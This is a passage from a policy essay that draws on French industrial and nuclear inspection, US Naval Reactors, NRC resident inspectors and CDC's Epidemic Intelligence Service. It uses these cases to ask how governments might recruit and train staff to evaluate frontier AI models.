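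On 4 January 1966 a fire at the Feyzin refinery, near Lyon, killed 18 people and exposed how disorganised industrial inspection was. The state turned to the mining service, whose engineers had experience preventing accidents underground. Some of its offices took on the work in 1967 and others not until the early 1970s. Most of its staff were near the mines, so the service was strong in the Loire coalfield and weak in the neighbouring Rhône, where much of the chemical industry was. Many older engineers stayed with the mines and left factories to younger colleagues. Inspectors later recalled that for the first two years they all worked as they saw fit, and that manufacturers sometimes rang them to offer improvements to plants the inspectors knew nothing about.

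The environment ministry, founded in 1971, pressed for several hundred extra posts, and three special recruitment rounds between 1972 and 1974 brought in chemical engineers. Their colleagues expected them to analyse anything, but one recalled that his school had taught him to size reactors and distillation columns and hardly anything about factory waste. The inspectors learned mostly by visiting factories. At their first metal-treatment works they saw only rows of tanks, and they began to understand such works after visiting about ten. Wolpin (2007) adds in *1970, l'invention de l'environnement* that the reorganisation after Feyzin also led to a training centre for public and private staff. She planned courses there, which may help explain her warm account of how well inspectors and operators now work together.

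Later recruits came mainly from the mining schools at Douai and Alès. They were engineers of industry and mines, a body that ranked below the Corps des Mines. Members of the Corps des Mines usually ran the regional offices. So the Polytechnique graduates whom admirers of the French system have in mind seldom inspected the tanks themselves.

This episode is the most encouraging one for supporters of a corps. The state assigned engineers who already knew how to inspect to an unfamiliar industry, and they became competent at inspecting it within about a decade. But they had time to learn because metal-treatment works changed slowly. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so the tenth model a trainee evaluates may work quite differently from the first.

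The inspectors had real power over factories but preferred to persuade. They examined each permit application and drafted its conditions, and a 1976 law gave the state stronger sanctions. But in the 1970s they also compared suppliers' quotes for chimney filters on manufacturers' behalf and socialised with fellow engineers in industry. In 1995 one regional office advised its staff that penalising every breach would spoil the atmosphere of cooperation. Inspectors saw a formal report of an offence as a sign that they had failed. By the late 1990s environmental groups were accusing them of being too close to industry, and the ministry had begun a reform that set out clearer procedures.

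The reform was under way when a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse in September 2001, killing 31 people. The state already treated the plant as high-risk under the Seveso directives, the European rules on major industrial accidents. But accident planning there had concentrated on toxic gas leaks rather than the store that exploded. An evaluation that starts from the wrong threat can fail in the same way, even if the evaluators carry it out well. A 2003 law tightened controls on building near the most dangerous sites. The government later moved the inspectors out of regional offices that also promoted industry and into new regional environment directorates, a change that the chair of an Assemblée nationale hearing described as profound.

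### Nuclear reactors and the Creusot Forge records

France separated nuclear inspection from the promotion of nuclear power in stages. In 1973 the government set up a small central safety service inside the industry ministry, which was also responsible for the reactor programme. In 2006 parliament made that service's successor an independent authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). ASN wrote detailed rules, inspected plants and could keep a reactor shut.

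Most of the deeper technical analysis came from outside ASN. At first, it was done by specialists at the atomic energy commission, which also designed and ran reactors. From 2002 they worked in a separate public institute, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), which was much larger than ASN. When an operator submitted a safety case, IRSN's physicists and engineers checked the calculations and gave an opinion, and ASN decided what to do. A corps engineer might spend two or three years at ASN before moving on, whereas an IRSN specialist could make a career of studying how reactor fuel behaves in an accident. The two bodies merged in January 2025 to form the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). Supporters expected quicker decisions at a time when France was planning new reactors. Opponents, including many IRSN staff, feared that specialists would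 find it harder to disagree with decision-makers in the same body.

The system's best-known failure concerns Creusot Forge, a plant in Burgundy that makes large steel parts for reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the safety authority wrote to the electricity company EDF on 12 December 2005, warning of manufacturing irregularities at the forge and urging EDF to monitor work there closely. Areva, the French reactor builder, bought the forge the following year. According to World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks*, the forge made the top of the pressure vessel for the new Flamanville reactor in September 2006 and the bottom in January 2007. A later rule on the carbon content of steel also applied to these parts. Tests in late 2014 revealed an anomaly in the steel's composition, more than seven years after the forge made the parts.

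Areva ordered an outside audit of the forge in 2015, which found recurring quality problems, De Clercq reported for Reuters. ASN considered Areva's first audit of the plant's production too limited, according to *Anomalies et soupçons de falsifications sur le site Creusot Forge d'Areva* (2016), a set of slides from ANCCLI, the association of local committees that follow nuclear sites. The search then went back further, and in May 2016 ASN announced irregularities in the paperwork of about 400 components produced since 1965. ASN described them as "inconsistencies, modifications or omissions in the production files", affecting manufacturing parameters and test results, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Some of the records that inspectors relied on therefore did not match what the forge had done or measured. A judicial investigation into suspected falsification followed. An Areva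 executive maintained that the irregularities posed no safety problem.

ASN acted firmly once it learned of the irregularities. ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016) describes how the regulator did its own technical review of EDF's analyses, starting with the cases that mattered most for safety, and checked the affected parts before letting any reactor restart. By then EDF had identified 80 irregularities. Dalton's *Majority Of Most Significant Le Creusot Cases Do Not Pose Safety Challenges* (2016) reports that ASN and IRSN together examined the 23 most significant cases and concluded that 21 did not call the safety of the parts into question. Two EDF reactors stayed shut for months, and the forge stopped commercial production in late 2016. Areva and EDF then began reviewing every manufacturing file from the plant.

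The inspectors had suspected the right factory ten years earlier, and their persistence helped bring about the searches that exposed it. But they did not find the altered records themselves. ASN credits Areva's nuclear subsidiary with revealing the irregularities. The inspectors probably missed them because they were checking production files written by the manufacturer, and that kind of check can't catch a test result changed before the file reaches the inspector. The plant came under closer scrutiny because of a new measurement of the steel itself.

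ASN's reforms of June 2018 fit this explanation. They included better inspection methods, outside inspection bodies to help oversee manufacturing, and new measures on fraud (Kraev, 2018, *French Regulator Introduces Stricter Manufacturing Controls Following Le Creusot Problems*). A government that relies on an AI developer's own account of its safety tests is in the same position as the inspectors who read the forge's files. It needs people who can rerun at least some of the tests on the model itself.

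### Did builders and inspectors belong to the same corps?

Critics of French nuclear power have long complained, with some reason, that one small group of engineers both built the industry and regulated it. André-Claude Lacoste, who led ASN from 2006 to 2012, and Anne Lauvergeon, who ran Areva from 2001 to 2011, both belonged to the Corps des Mines. Other members worked at EDF, the atomic energy commission and the ministries. People who trained together and might want jobs in each other's organisations have reasons to avoid disagreeing in public.

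It is harder to establish whether this made inspection softer. The correspondence on Creusot Forge counts against the simple claim that it did, because the safety authority was warning EDF about the plant as early as 2005. In 2016 the authority kept reactors shut at great expense to a state-controlled company. After requests from the public, it published the record in *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (ASN, 2017). A critic could fairly answer that warning letters take little effort, and that an authority with fewer ties to the industry might have sent its own people to test the steel in 2006.

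Creusot Forge had also supplied parts for reactors abroad. ASN's *Multinational inspection of AREVA NP in its Creusot Forge plant* describes a visit in late 2016, after the scandal broke, that inspectors from the United States, Britain, Canada, China and Finland joined. These countries' regulators did not belong to a French corps, and they had not uncovered the altered records either. They were further from the plant and may have relied on the French authority, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it makes dependence on the manufacturer's paperwork a better explanation for the missed alterations than friendship within the corps.

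The older episodes also suggest that inspectors can be biased for reasons other than belonging to the same corps as the people they inspect. The boiler inspectors seem to have protected their own reputations, and the factory inspectors got on well with local managers, most of whom had never belonged to the Corps des Mines. Members of a new AI corps could therefore be lenient with developers even if they were barred from working for them. Having someone outside the corps repeat a sample of its tests and investigate its mistakes would be a better safeguard.

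### INESIA and the people who evaluate AI

France created the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) describes it as a first in Europe, but Britain's institute dates from 2023. According to InDiplomacy, the two government departments leading INESIA are the SGDSN, the defence and national security secretariat under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which deals with industrial policy.

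INESIA brings together four existing public bodies (LNE, 2025): ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computing; PEReN, a small unit of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms; and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. INESIA has no legal personality of its own. It therefore works mainly through its partners' staff and budgets, and setting it up did not in itself add any evaluators.

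The partners brought useful experience. LNE has specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and counts over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. These evaluations are good grounding in test design, but most predate the current generation of models, and checking whether a translation system is accurate is a different job from finding out whether an agent can take over a company's network. For the Paris summit, ANSSI (2025) organised a crisis exercise about cyberattacks on AI systems. It also wrote a risk analysis with Inria, LNE, PEReN and others, which 19 countries co-signed. Both concern the security of organisations that use AI rather than what a frontier model can do.

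INESIA also has much less authority than the boiler inspectors of 1823 had. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission holds the power to demand access to the largest general-purpose models. A French evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask its developer or work through the Commission.

The four partners' hiring practices leave little room for the corps system. Inria hires researchers, often with doctorates, through scientific competitions and on fixed-term contracts. LNE employs laboratory engineers on ordinary employment contracts. ANSSI relies heavily on contract specialists, and PEReN needs data scientists it can put to work immediately. A few young Mines engineers take their first posts at ANSSI, and other corps members may manage parts of this work, but researchers and contract staff are more likely to design and run the tests.

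France has trained state engineers for almost three centuries, but it still turned to specialist bodies to evaluate AI. Similarly, the mining engineers depended on the Academy for their physics, and the nuclear regulator ASN depended on IRSN for its reactor calculations. In each case the corps supplied inspectors and senior officials who could apply rules across the country and make companies comply, but it rarely supplied the deepest technical knowledge. A general engineering corps therefore does not give a government AI evaluators.

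The French record is weaker evidence against a corps designed for AI evaluation from the start. The existing corps train people for varied careers in management, and few of their younger members had gone into digital technology by about 2021. A specialised corps could keep its members on technical work for longer and rotate them through a laboratory like LNE or Inria. It would then be closer to IRSN with a service obligation than to the Corps des Mines. The state would still need someone with the authority to act on the specialists' findings.

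## The United States: nuclear inspectors trained by the government

The United States has two government bodies that train their own staff to oversee reactors. Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and it directs the private companies that build those reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power stations. Both train people to work on one technology, so they are a better guide to a specialised AI corps than France's general engineering corps is.

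### How Naval Reactors chooses and trains its engineers

Naval Reactors grew out of a small group of naval officers who went to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1946 under Captain Hyman Rickover. Within seven years they had the country's first power reactor running, and Rickover, later an admiral, stayed in charge until 1982. Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* describes how the organisation manages its people. He had been an engineer there and wanted the Department of Energy to learn from its methods, so his account is admiring.

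Rickover began with experienced people from the Navy and from other government technology programmes. His early screening was poor, and he had to let some of them go. From 1949, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, he sent engineering officers, whom he had interviewed and selected, to a graduate programme in nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before they joined his staff. By the 1960s headquarters trained its own engineers and avoided hiring experienced people from outside.

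Officers who wanted a headquarters job had to be in the top tenth of their class at a reputable university. Three senior engineers or officers from different divisions then interviewed each candidate. They had no set questions, but they might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, then discuss hobbies or world affairs. They cared most about intelligence, forcefulness and common sense. Forcefulness makes sense as a criterion because a 25-year-old might have to reject the work of a contractor's senior designer. The admiral in charge held the last interview and made the decision. This was still the practice years after Rickover left. A midshipman who wrote about his visit in USNI Blog's *Underway on Nuclear Power!* had two technical interviews and then about five minutes with the director.

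Selection by interview is almost the opposite of the French choice by class rank. It takes a lot of senior staff time, since Naval Reactors set aside whole days for interviews and let only the most urgent duties interrupt them. An institute with a few dozen recruits a year could spare that time, but a large civil service probably couldn't.

According to the U.S. Navy's *What to Expect*, new engineers now start with a nine-week course at headquarters, then spend two weeks at a training reactor, six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School near Pittsburgh and about three weeks at a shipyard. In Krahn's time, the Bettis course covered reactor physics, fluid mechanics, materials, statistics and instrumentation. Students finished by designing a naval reactor to a given specification, and they had to show that it would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core. Afterwards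 they worked shifts at an operating reactor to learn how it behaved.

Naval Nuclear Laboratory, the programme's prime contractor, runs this school, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships. Krahn explained that the laboratory's working engineers taught most of the classes to keep the material current. So the government's overseers learn from the people they will oversee. The Navy also trains contractor staff. Recruits to the laboratory's *Nuclear Operations Program* spend the first six months of their fifteen-month training at the Navy's own nuclear power school.

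Engineers join as naval officers and owe the Navy a first tour, which Krahn put at two to five years. Naval Reactors treats it as a trial and does not ask weak performers to stay. Keeping engineers for long careers was harder, because the Navy normally moved its engineering officers to a new job every three or four years. Rickover thought nobody could master nuclear work in that time. He won longer postings for his officers, but the promotion system penalised them for staying, so they either left Naval Reactors or resigned from the Navy and continued the work as civilians. An AI corps inside an ordinary civil service would probably face the same conflict, because rewarding officials for changing jobs penalises those who stay long enough to become experts.

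The director also serves an eight-year term, set by a 1982 executive order that Congress later made permanent. A director with that much time can see a reactor design through from drawing board to sea trials and has less need to please whoever decides their next job. Directors don't always serve the full term, though. Admiral John Richardson became director in 2012 and left after about three years to lead the Navy.

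### How a small customer controls large contractors

Naval Reactors has a small headquarters, with roughly 500 people according to WayUp's recruitment advertisement *Nuclear Engineer (Naval Reactors Engineer)*. In 2014 the Navy had 83 nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers, according to PBS. Contractors do most of the work. When Krahn was writing, Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory, Babcock and Wilcox made the reactor cores, and private shipyards assembled the ships.

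Krahn contrasted "technical direction", as Naval Reactors practises it, with the "management oversight" he saw at the Department of Energy. Under technical direction, a contractor proposes a design or procedure. An engineer at headquarters examines the technical argument, checks it against standards that Naval Reactors has written, and approves the proposal, rejects it or sends it back. Junior engineers cannot approve anything until they have earned the authority to sign, which comes in several levels and is one of the last qualifications they get. The engineer who signs has to be about as good as the contractor's best technical people. Otherwise headquarters could not find fault with the contractor's recommendations and would have to accept them.

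Naval Reactors also keeps an office at each contractor's site, run by a headquarters engineer called a field representative, who checks that the contractor is following headquarters' directives. Candidates need a strong record at headquarters. They then spend one or two years as an assistant at a field office, where they take written and oral examinations about that site, and they need the backing of the representative there before they can run an office. The posting is temporary, and those who do well can expect a senior job when they return. Most of the organisation's top managers have served in the field. Ambitious engineers therefore have reason to take the posting and to keep headquarters' good opinion while they live among contractors.

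Naval Reactors is also the customer. It sets the selection and training standards for contractor staff whose jobs are critical to nuclear safety, such as the physicists who start up a new core. Contractors usually consult it before making major personnel changes. Most contracts go to a single supplier after tough bargaining, and some of these relationships have lasted since the 1940s and 1950s, which gives both sides time to build expertise. But the Navy can't easily change suppliers, since one shipyard, Newport News, has built every nuclear-powered carrier. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on headquarters' ability to win technical arguments.

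### The safety record and the examination cheating

Krahn credited Naval Reactors with building and safely operating more reactors than any other American programme. The Navy maintains that it has never had a reactor accident, and that none caused the loss of its nuclear submarines Thresher and Scorpion in the 1960s. The record is impressive even though secrecy keeps outsiders from checking much of it. It is harder to know how much selection and training contributed, because the Navy also had generous funding, cautious designs and military discipline, and no other American programme offers a clean comparison.

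The best-known failure of the training system became known in February 2014, when a sailor reported that instructors on a moored training ship in Charleston, South Carolina, were cheating on the examination for engineering watch supervisors. According to *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014), investigators concluded that a file of old examinations and answers had probably left a secure system between 2004 and 2006. Sailors passed it around by personal email for at least seven years. The file stayed useful because the examination had hardly changed since 2004.

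The people involved were experienced senior sailors who trained others. The Navy investigated 78 of them, cleared 32 and expelled 34, and ten of the most serious cases went to criminal investigators. At least 32 people on the ship had known about the scheme, and seven of them said they had kept quiet because they feared repercussions. A sailor came forward after reading about Air Force officers who had cheated on nuclear weapons tests. The officer responsible for approving the examination did not know about the scheme. Press Herald also reports an earlier case on the submarine USS Memphis in 2010.

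The cheating seems to have been confined to one unit, and nobody has linked it to a reactor fault. But Naval Reactors uses examinations at almost every stage of a career, and an examination that stays the same for a decade eventually measures who has obtained the answers. AI evaluators face the same problem when a model has seen the questions in training and scores too high. A corps would need to keep renewing both the tests it gives its members and the ones it gives models.

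### The NRC's resident inspectors

The NRC has no contracts with the plants it oversees, so it relies on the law. Its regulations require a plant's owner to admit its inspectors and show them records. Inspectors stationed at a plant get the same immediate access as regular employees, and the owner must give them a free office. When the NRC finds a problem, it can fine the owner and can change, suspend or revoke the plant's licence, which includes ordering the plant to shut down, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. In the 28 years to 2004, the NRC ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

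In 2004, fees from the companies the NRC regulates covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget, or 87%. An AI evaluation body could be funded similarly if a legislature made the fees mandatory. Voluntary fees would be much worse, because developers could stop paying after a bad result.

Resident inspectors live near a plant and work there every day. They tour the site, watch tests and maintenance, and read the fault reports that the owner's staff write. Staff at a typical plant write several thousand of these a year. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the NRC still plans to keep at least two residents at every operating reactor. Specialists from regional offices and headquarters visit for particular inspections.

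The NRC trains resident inspectors in three phases, called Fundamental, Basic and Apprentice. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) lists law and regulatory practice alongside technical expertise and skill in dealing with people. After the first two phases, trainees take an assessment of their readiness for a site. They then move to a plant as apprentices, where they can do basic inspections on their own while they finish the programme. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) provides for a board to assess their practical ability. The NRC calls the programme competency-based, meaning that trainees must demonstrate the required skills to qualify.

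To guard against regulatory capture, the NRC limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site, according to a vacancy notice copied in DEJobs' *Job Information*. Some residents must also spend at least a week each year inspecting a different site to keep them objective, according to NRC (2026), whose rules appear to cover fuel facilities. The same rules allow about three months for an outgoing inspector to hand over to a successor, which preserves some of the local knowledge that would otherwise be lost through rotation.

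### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped over. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. But cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack, and the acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining was not designed for that purpose and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the emergency systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later roughly estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way.

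The corrosion had been going on for at least four years, with NRC inspectors on site throughout. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* shows that they had seen a good deal of evidence. Boric acid coated the reactor building's air coolers, which plant staff had to clean 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. It also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors, which staff had once replaced monthly and now sometimes replaced daily. In 1999 the filters started to pick up a reddish-brown powder. A laboratory found iron oxide in it and suggested that it came from a very small steam leak. Five consecutive inspection reports that year discussed the leakage or its effects, and the last recorded that nobody knew where the rust was coming from.

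The clearest warning came in the spring of 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel and the senior resident inspector learned that there was boric acid on the reactor lid. One of the plant's reports described an estimated 15 gallons of red-brown deposits, but the inspector later remembered white crystals and nothing alarming. He did not follow up or tell his supervisor. He had reviewed the plant's corrosion programme favourably the year before and trusted its staff to deal with the problem.

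His training had not prepared him to recognise the danger. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been taught about boric acid corrosion or the cracking that caused the leak. Yet the industry had reported damage from such leaks for more than thirty years, and a French reactor had shown the same type of cracking in 1991. Some people at the NRC also knew of tests in which leaking acid corroded steel at about four inches a year, but this knowledge had not reached the inspector at the plant.

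Davis-Besse also had too few inspectors. For about a year from November 1998, it had one resident inspector instead of two, because the senior inspector had moved to another plant and the NRC was slow to choose a replacement. Inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region. Two of the people who filled vacancies there had not yet qualified. Managers at the regional office were busy with three other sites in long shutdowns, and because they regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, it got fewer inspections and fewer questions when it needed more. Any corps that rotates its members will have gaps like this unless it has qualified people to spare.

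The owner, FirstEnergy, also gave the NRC a misleading picture. In presentations in late 2001, it admitted that some deposits remained on the lid but did not disclose their extent or rust colour, which its own videotapes showed. NRC staff saw still images of cleaner areas. The task force thought accurate information might have helped the agency find the damage a few months sooner. When GAO criticised its oversight, the NRC replied that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. GAO thought it relied on them too much. The French inspectors who read altered files from Creusot Forge had also depended on the manufacturer, but the NRC had less excuse because it had an inspector who could have examined the lid.

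### The delayed shutdown

Before anyone found the hole, the NRC nearly ordered the plant to shut down. In August 2001, after serious cracks turned up at another plant, it asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

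GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant and had used rules meant for licence changes. The NRC took more than a year to give its reasons for the decision. GAO also found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC disagreed that it needed new guidance on shutdowns.

ENR reports that the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, went further and concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply rejected this conclusion. The finding, as quoted in NRC (2003), connects the concern about cost to one of the agency's official goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners.

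If the inspector general was right, limiting how many years an inspector could spend at one site would not have helped. That limit protects against inspectors growing too fond of the local staff, but here the pressure would have come from the agency's own priorities, which affect a new inspector as much as one in their seventh year. The legal power to close a plant was not enough either. An agency also has to decide in advance what evidence would make it use that power, because every shutdown is expensive and there is always an argument for waiting a few more weeks.

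Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required closer examination of reactor lids and trained its inspectors about boric acid. Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004. The shutdown and restart preparations had cost its owner about $640 million.

### Losing trained staff

The NRC has recently lost staff much faster than it has hired them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior executives and technical experts, and had hired only 59, a net loss of 451, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The agency's budget request for the 2027 financial year provides for a staff of 2,606, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners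 talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026), and asks for about 8% less money than the year before.

The losses followed political decisions. President Trump signed an order in May 2025 to restructure the agency, and by November dozens of staff had left, including senior leaders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025). As the headline suggests, the administration was by then arguing that the agency needed to grow to license new reactors. A 2025 NRC document lists six senior resident inspectors among the staff on paid leave under a resignation scheme. Senior resident inspectors would normally train apprentices at the plants.

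The amount of inspection has also fallen. Morgan Lewis explains that in 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, when they had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum. In April 2026 the NRC approved wider changes to the inspection programme after reviewing years of plant performance. Better-run plants may well need fewer checks, but inspectors spent so little time at Davis-Besse in 1999 because it also had a good record.

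A reorganisation in the summer of 2026 created an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026). It is too early to know whether this will make up for the departures. A government that builds a corps of AI evaluators should expect that a later government may want to shrink it. Ministers could still pay members to leave, even if a service obligation stopped them from quitting.

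### Which of these conditions exist for AI

Contractors and plant operators could not easily refuse access to Naval Reactors or the NRC. A Naval Reactors field representative works for the contractor's customer, and an NRC resident inspector has a legal right to enter the plant. AISI, by contrast, tests unreleased models because developers agree. Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI developer with continuing access, are the closest equivalent to resident inspectors, but they would need a similar legal right to stay after finding something awkward for the developer.

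Naval Reactors' authority would be harder to reproduce. It decides what the Navy will buy, and naval reactors would have no market without it. Governments buy AI systems too, but frontier developers have many other customers and can do without one. The NRC's kind of authority is a more realistic model because a legislature can create it by law.

An AI institute could copy much of the training, including the interviews, the on-site apprenticeship and the final design project. For the project, each trainee might build and run a full evaluation that senior staff then try to break. The institute could also ask developers' engineers to teach, as the Bettis laboratory's engineers do. The Navy can insist on this because it pays for the laboratory, but an AI institute would have to persuade companies to spare some of their highest-paid engineers.

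AI changes faster than the technologies that reactor engineers and the French factory inspectors had to learn. Reactor physics is the same as it was in 1949, and an engineer can use what the Bettis course teaches for a whole career. Even with that advantage, the NRC failed to tell its inspectors about a danger that the industry had known about for decades. AI evaluators would have to learn about new kinds of failure within months of their discovery. They would need to work in a research group frequently, and they would need researchers who made a point of telling them what to look for.

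Rickover's early years may be a better model for an AI corps than the system he ended up with. He first recruited experienced people wherever he could find them, and relied on his own graduates only once they could match the contractors' engineers. The graduates of an AI corps might never reach that level, in which case the corps would have to keep hiring experienced outsiders.

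## The United States: disease investigators trained on the job

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a two-year fellowship at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. It recruits qualified doctors, veterinarians, nurses and scientists, who learn to investigate outbreaks mostly by doing it under supervision. EIS officers take a one-month course before starting work, compared with the six months that Naval Reactors engineers spend at reactor school.

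Alexander Langmuir, CDC's chief epidemiologist, founded the service in 1951, during the Korean War, when officials feared a biological attack. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through a population, would have to work out whether an epidemic was natural or deliberate. The country had too few of them even for ordinary civilian work. Langmuir and Andrews (1952) presented the new service to other public health professionals as a defence measure in *Biological Warfare Defense*. Langmuir also wanted close ties with state and local health departments, which would usually see an outbreak first.

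The first class had 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, according to CDC's *Timeline*. Young doctors could join instead of being drafted into the armed forces, which helped recruitment until the draft ended in 1973. The officers soon found plenty of peacetime work, such as leading the 1955 effort that traced 260 polio cases to unsafe vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. An AI corps would also need a steady supply of ordinary cases, because its members would get little practice if they only waited for a catastrophe.

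### Who gets in and where they go

Most applicants need a doctorate or a clinical degree with a licence to practise, though nurses can apply with a bachelor's degree. CDC interviews candidates in September and the fellowship starts the following July. CDC chose 47 of 340 applicants for the class of 2025, according to its *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). That class included 15 physicians, 5 veterinarians and 23 doctoral scientists in fields ranging from epidemiology to anthropology.

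Officers and prospective host offices interview and rank one another, and CDC then matches them. Candidates must be willing to move, and CDC's *Fellow Eligibility & Requirements* warns that the programme cannot guarantee where they will go. In July 2025, 53 of the 95 serving officers worked at CDC sites, and nearly all the others worked at state, local or tribal health departments. An officer in a state health department has supervisors there and one at CDC, and can call on CDC's laboratories and statisticians.

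Pay starts at the same grade for everyone, whatever they earned before. A CDC advertisement for the class of 2027 offers at least $81,000 a year, and physicians may get another $20,000. A physician in private practice typically earns more than twice as much. Federal cybersecurity scholarships pay for a degree and require service afterwards, whereas EIS officers serve while they train. The EIS has sometimes helped officers in selected field posts repay student loans, but CDC's *Review Salary and Benefits Information* shows that the accompanying service agreement lasted only two years, the same as the fellowship.

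### How officers learn

Classroom teaching takes up about 10% of the fellowship, according to CDC's *What Fellows Do*. The opening course covers outbreak investigation, data analysis and talking to the public about risk. Officers return for a week in October to practise writing, presenting and dealing with reporters, and for another week the following August to study leadership and scientific writing.

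They spend the rest of their time on cases and projects. Each officer must take part in a field investigation, analyse health data and write a paper for a scientific journal. They must also evaluate whether a surveillance system, which a health department uses to collect reports of a disease, detects what it should. These requirements stop a busy office from giving an officer only routine work for two years.

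The method needs many supervisors. CDC's *Host Site Eligibility & Requirements* allows a primary supervisor only one officer at a time and calls for about four hours of direct supervision a week, with more at the start. The primary supervisor must have worked in applied epidemiology for at least two years and must be an EIS graduate or have the programme's approval. A second supervisor must be ready to take over. Under these rules, the 95 officers serving in 2025 needed 95 primary supervisors and at least as many second supervisors.

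A 2021 investigation shows what officers can do early in their training. Four people in Kansas, Texas, Minnesota and Georgia caught melioidosis, a bacterial infection that people usually get from soil or water in the tropics, and two of them died. None had travelled abroad. State health departments sent samples to CDC, whose laboratory sequenced the bacteria and found that all four strains were closely related, so the patients had probably caught the disease from the same source, perhaps an imported product.

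Julia Petras, who had joined the EIS that July, was one of the investigators who interviewed families and collected samples. She later said in CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2025) that "the source was still out there", threatening other families. In October the laboratory found the bacterium in a bottle of aromatherapy room spray from the Georgia patient's home. Walmart, the spray's American retailer, recalled about 3,900 bottles. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the investigation in March 2022, eight months after Petras started, with her as a co-author.

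Few officers get a case this dramatic, but their cases vary widely. In the 2025 financial year, officers helped Texas investigate measles, Alabama investigate severe reactions to an injected antibiotic, and Wyoming deal with guests' exposure to bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park.

### What became of the alumni

CDC reports that most officers stay in public health, but its figures vary. It put the share of recent graduates who stayed at 97% in August 2025, about 90% in February 2026 and 88% in August 2026. It does not say which classes each figure covers, so the drop may not be a real trend. "Public health-related" work can include jobs outside government.

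In late 2023, CDC invited 200 people from the classes of 2016, 2018 and 2020 to take a survey, and 156 answered at least part of it, according to CDC's *What's Next?*. Of the 142 who answered a question about progress at work, 123 reported a promotion or more responsibility. Those who had left the field may have been less likely to reply, and people early in their careers often get promoted anyway.

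In *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, Winquist and colleagues (2022) listed everyone they could find who had held one of five kinds of public health leadership post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and matched the names against EIS records. Alumni made up 185 of the 353 people, or 52%. They had held 4 of the 12 CDC directorships since 1953, and accounted for 29 of 50 directors of CDC centres and 61 of 175 state epidemiologists.

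This is good evidence that the EIS supplies a large share of public health leaders. It can't show what proportion of officers become leaders, because the researchers did not track each class over time. It also can't show how much the training helped, because the programme accepts only about one applicant in seven, and those people might have done well without it. Most of the researchers worked at CDC, and they chose posts for which records were easy to find. The alumni share was highest (70 of 78) among epidemiologists whom CDC places in state and local health departments, one of the two posts the researchers considered less senior.

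Postings may also influence careers. Of the alumni who became state epidemiologists, 66% had spent their fellowship at a state or local department. Some probably wanted state work from the start and ranked those placements highly. Still, a government that wants evaluators in several agencies would have good reason to place trainees there early.

### Copies in other countries

CDC has helped many countries set up field epidemiology training programmes modelled on EIS. Health ministries run the programmes, and trainees work on the ministry's own problems under experienced epidemiologists. CDC developed a standard curriculum that each country can adapt.

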